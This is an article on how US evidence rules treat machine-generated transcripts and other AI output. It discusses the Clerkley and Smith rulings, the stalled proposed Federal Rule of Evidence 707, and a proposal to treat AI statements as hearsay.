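Rule 1002 requires a party who wants to prove what is on a recording to produce the original, so a prosecutor cannot normally offer a machine transcript in place of the audio. There is an exception if the original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the other evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. If a police force kept its transcripts for longer than its recordings, a court might have only the transcripts to rely on.

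Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if a risk such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, argues in the agenda book that judges cannot use Rule 403 to exclude evidence just because it is unreliable. He cites several appeals court decisions that require judges to assess the value of evidence as if the jury believed it.

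Rule 403 provides a better objection to a transcript, because a wrong transcript may prime jurors to mishear the recording it is supposed to explain. A judge could accept that argument without deciding whether the software is generally reliable.

Rule 702 does test reliability, but only for expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

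- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

If a phonetics expert relied on speech recognition, a judge could examine the software under Rule 702. But the rule would not clearly apply if an officer with no expertise used the software to produce the same transcript. A party might therefore face an easier test by not using an expert.

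### The Oklahoma subtitles

In *Clerkley v. City of Oklahoma City* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma barred Lorenzo Clerkley from showing jurors his subtitled versions of two officers' body-camera videos. Clerkley was suing the city and a police officer over a 2019 incident. The judge issued the ruling four days before the trial.

Each video was about 12 minutes long and showed a fast-moving police response, with people talking over each other and unidentified voices on a radio. The subtitles covered only some of the speech and were sometimes wrong. They quoted an officer as saying "man" when the judge thought he had more likely said "male". Clerkley's lawyers offered to correct the mistakes and suggested either warning the jury or using the videos only as demonstrative aids. The judge still excluded the videos under Rule 403.

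It is unclear from the order whether software wrote the subtitles. Clerkley's lawyers had not told the court who wrote them or how, and the judge held that this made it impossible to authenticate them. The ruling suggests that a party who cannot explain how a transcript was made may be unable to use it, but it is not a decision about AI.

The ruling is a weaker guide to indistinct recordings. The sound was fairly good, and the judge thought that people could understand most or all of the dialogue without subtitles, so excluding the subtitles deprived the jury of little. Jurors would need the text more with an indistinct recording, such as one from a bugged car, and the judge would find it harder to tell whether the text was wrong.

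### The question about an attorney

In *United States v. Smith*, a child sexual exploitation case in Michigan, the government supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview. In his order of 15 June 2026, quoted by eDiscovery Today, Judge Terrence Berg noted that no court reporter had reviewed or verified the transcript, which the government had provided "for convenience in following the audio recording".

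American police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who clearly asks for a lawyer. According to the transcript, Smith said, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Berg listened to the recording and found that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

The software had turned a question into a statement by changing one short word. The statement would have given Smith a much stronger argument that the police should have stopped the interview. The judge held that the question, which only raised the possibility of having a lawyer, was not a clear request for one. He found that Smith had given up his right to remain silent, and he refused to exclude the interview.

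The error did not affect the result because the judge checked the audio, in which the words were clear. He did not have to decide whether a jury could read the transcript. Treating an unverified transcript as a convenience is still risky. If the software had made the opposite mistake and turned a request for a lawyer into a question, a defence lawyer who read only the transcript might never have raised the point.

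### What Rule 707 would require

On 2 May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new rule on "machine-generated evidence" for public comment. The committee's main concern was the gap in Rule 702. It voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department against, according to the law firm Proskauer. A more senior committee approved publication in June, and the comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

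The published rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

In its report of 17 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the text, replacing "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and dropping the exemption for simple instruments. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

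The draft note accompanying the rule lists questions for judges to consider. They are general, but it is easy to see what they would mean for speech recognition:

| Question in the draft note | What a judge could ask about a transcript |
|---|---|
| Does the training data represent the people in the case? | Did the software learn from enough speakers with the defendant's accent? |
| Has anyone tested the system in similar circumstances? | Did the tests use distant, overlapping speech or only clear recordings? |
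| What records does the system keep, and can others reproduce its output? | Did the police save the audio, the software version and the first draft? |
| Have independent researchers evaluated it? | Do the results come only from the company selling it? |
| Does the other side have enough information about how it works? | Can the defence run its own tests? |

A machine transcript of a very poor recording would probably be inadmissible. The note says that judges should usually reject the output of a process that nobody can explain, unless other evidence, such as validation studies, shows that it rarely makes mistakes. Engineers can describe how speech recognition works in general, but they may not be able to explain why it chose one word over another in a particular sentence. Speech recognition's error rates on police radio were also high.

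In its comment on the rule, the New York City Bar Association also noted that large language models can give different answers to the same request, so judges would have to decide how much a reliable system's answers may vary. Judges would face the same question about transcripts, given Loakes's repeated runs of Whisper.

### Would it apply to a transcript used as an aid?

The rule probably does not apply to machine-generated transcripts, for two reasons. It covers only evidence, and a transcript that jurors use only to follow a recording is usually not evidence of the words. It also covers only material that would require an expert if a person presented it. Under *Devous*, an ordinary transcriber or a participant in the conversation can vouch for a transcript, so courts do not generally treat transcription as expert work.

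Federal courts distinguish between evidence and illustrative aids, which help jurors understand evidence but prove nothing. In an article quoted in the agenda book, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney predict that judges will often allow charts and animations made with generative AI as illustrative aids, because the test concerns the finished product and not how it was made. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a machine transcript.

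In *United States v. Onori* (1976), the Fifth Circuit compared using a transcript to using expert testimony to help jurors understand other evidence. The comparison is strongest when the recording is so poor that jurors cannot make out the words without help. If jurors believe that a man said "gun" only because the word appears in the transcript, they are relying on the transcript as evidence of what he said, not just as an aid to following the recording.

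A judge who accepted this argument could apply Rule 707 to transcripts of indistinct recordings but not clear ones. The draft does not make that distinction, and the committee's report does not discuss transcripts of recorded evidence. A party could therefore avoid the rule by calling a machine transcript an aid, even in the cases where it would influence jurors most.

The rule would more likely apply if a prosecutor asked jurors to accept the machine's transcript as proof of words they could not hear themselves. It might also cover recordings "enhanced" with AI, since a party would usually offer the altered sound as evidence. Capra expects courts to see such recordings by the end of 2028.

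If an officer has corrected a transcript, it may also be hard to tell which parts came from the machine. The Justice Department raised this problem with business meeting minutes that an AI tool drafts and a person reviews. It said that courts typically admit such records because a person was involved, and that it would often be impossible to separate out the machine's contribution afterwards.

Police could largely avoid that practical objection by saving the software's first draft. It is also unclear why a person's involvement should settle the matter, since people in the York experiment often missed the machine's errors.

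### Objections from both sides

Of the 59 public comments on Rule 707, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department argued that the rule addressed a largely hypothetical problem. It said that courts had handled machine output effectively for years, and that lawyers could use a vague new rule to challenge routine evidence such as security videos, door-access logs and hospital monitors.

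The department also thought the rule was circular. It said that Rule 702 already applies if machine output needs an expert, and that neither rule applies if the output does not need one. Capra answers that Rule 702 applies only when an expert testifies, so it has no clear effect when a party presents the output alone. He has the better argument on this point, because the choice to leave out the expert creates the problem.

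One of the department's examples would be misleading if lawyers applied it to speech recognition. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had allowed evidence from Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones, without an expert. Extracting a text message only copies words somebody typed, whereas speech recognition has to interpret sound.

Defence lawyers disagreed about the rule. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, supported it because police and other witnesses were already presenting the results of analytical software that they could not explain. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that it would encourage parties to remove experts from trials and would entrench outdated ideas about technology in the law. It also wanted the rule to require disclosure of information about the software before trial.

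The American Civil Liberties Union strongly favoured a rule but wanted it to always require an expert. It argued that documents cannot be cross-examined and often come from the company selling the software. Requiring an expert would give defendants more protection, but it would also make it expensive for them to use machine evidence themselves, such as a transcript containing a denial that the police version left out.

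Others thought the committee had chosen the wrong test. The Center for Democracy and Technology said that what makes a human expert reliable differs from what makes AI reliable, and wanted separate criteria for AI. Capra replied that judges would then apply different standards to the same software depending on whether an expert testified. He also thinks Rule 702 is flexible enough to cover problems such as biased training data.

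Some critics said that parties would call an expert under Rule 702 and never use the new Rule 707. Capra regards that as a success, comparing Rule 707 to "a road sign that says 'Go Back'". With transcripts, however, a party can also avoid the rule by offering the text as an aid.

Several commenters asked for more information about the software. Robert Thies, a lawyer who supported the rule, said a party should normally have to identify, among other things, the version, the settings that affected the result and any changes people made to the output. These details would be especially useful for transcripts because they would help the defence find out whether a disputed phrase came from the software or an officer. California and Utah require disclosure when AI helps to write a police report, but Rule 707's notice provision would apply only to evidence covered by the rule.

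### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a different solution. In the abstract of his article, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he accepts that the evidence rules have a gap when non-expert witnesses testify about AI output. He gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit.

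If another person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would normally prevent the officer from repeating it in court to prove it was true. The rule exists largely because the other side cannot cross-examine someone who is not in court. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Judges could still admit some of them, since the hearsay rule has many exceptions.

The advisory committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably does not apply to machine output, because a machine cannot be cross-examined. Bellin's proposal would change the rule, so the committee's view does not refute it. It is less clear whether exceptions designed for people would separate reliable software from unreliable software. The circumstances in which a person makes a statement may make it more trustworthy, but speech recognition software can be wrong even though it has no motive to lie.

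A machine transcript offered to prove what somebody said resembles a written statement by a transcriber who never comes to court. The proposal would treat the two alike, so a prosecutor would gain no advantage by replacing a typist with software. But a transcript offered only as an aid might escape this rule too, because the prosecutor could say that the recording, not the transcript, was the proof.

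### The position in December 2026

Rule 707 remains a draft. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 that the revised version would need another round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. It chose instead to hear in the autumn from technology experts and others working on AI and law, partly to find out whether the rule was needed. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as a dramatic delay.

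The published wording of the proposed rule "did not survive its public comment period", in the words of Bellin's abstract, but the committee kept the basic idea and continued to study it. It scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice, which had opposed the published version as too permissive, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether lawyers could properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

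By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The evidence rule changes that the judiciary put out for comment in 2026 concern preliminary findings of fact and tribal records, not AI.

Even if the committee revives Rule 707, courts will not be able to apply it soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, a defence lawyer will first have to find out that software produced a transcript, and then object to it mainly on authentication and Rule 403 grounds.
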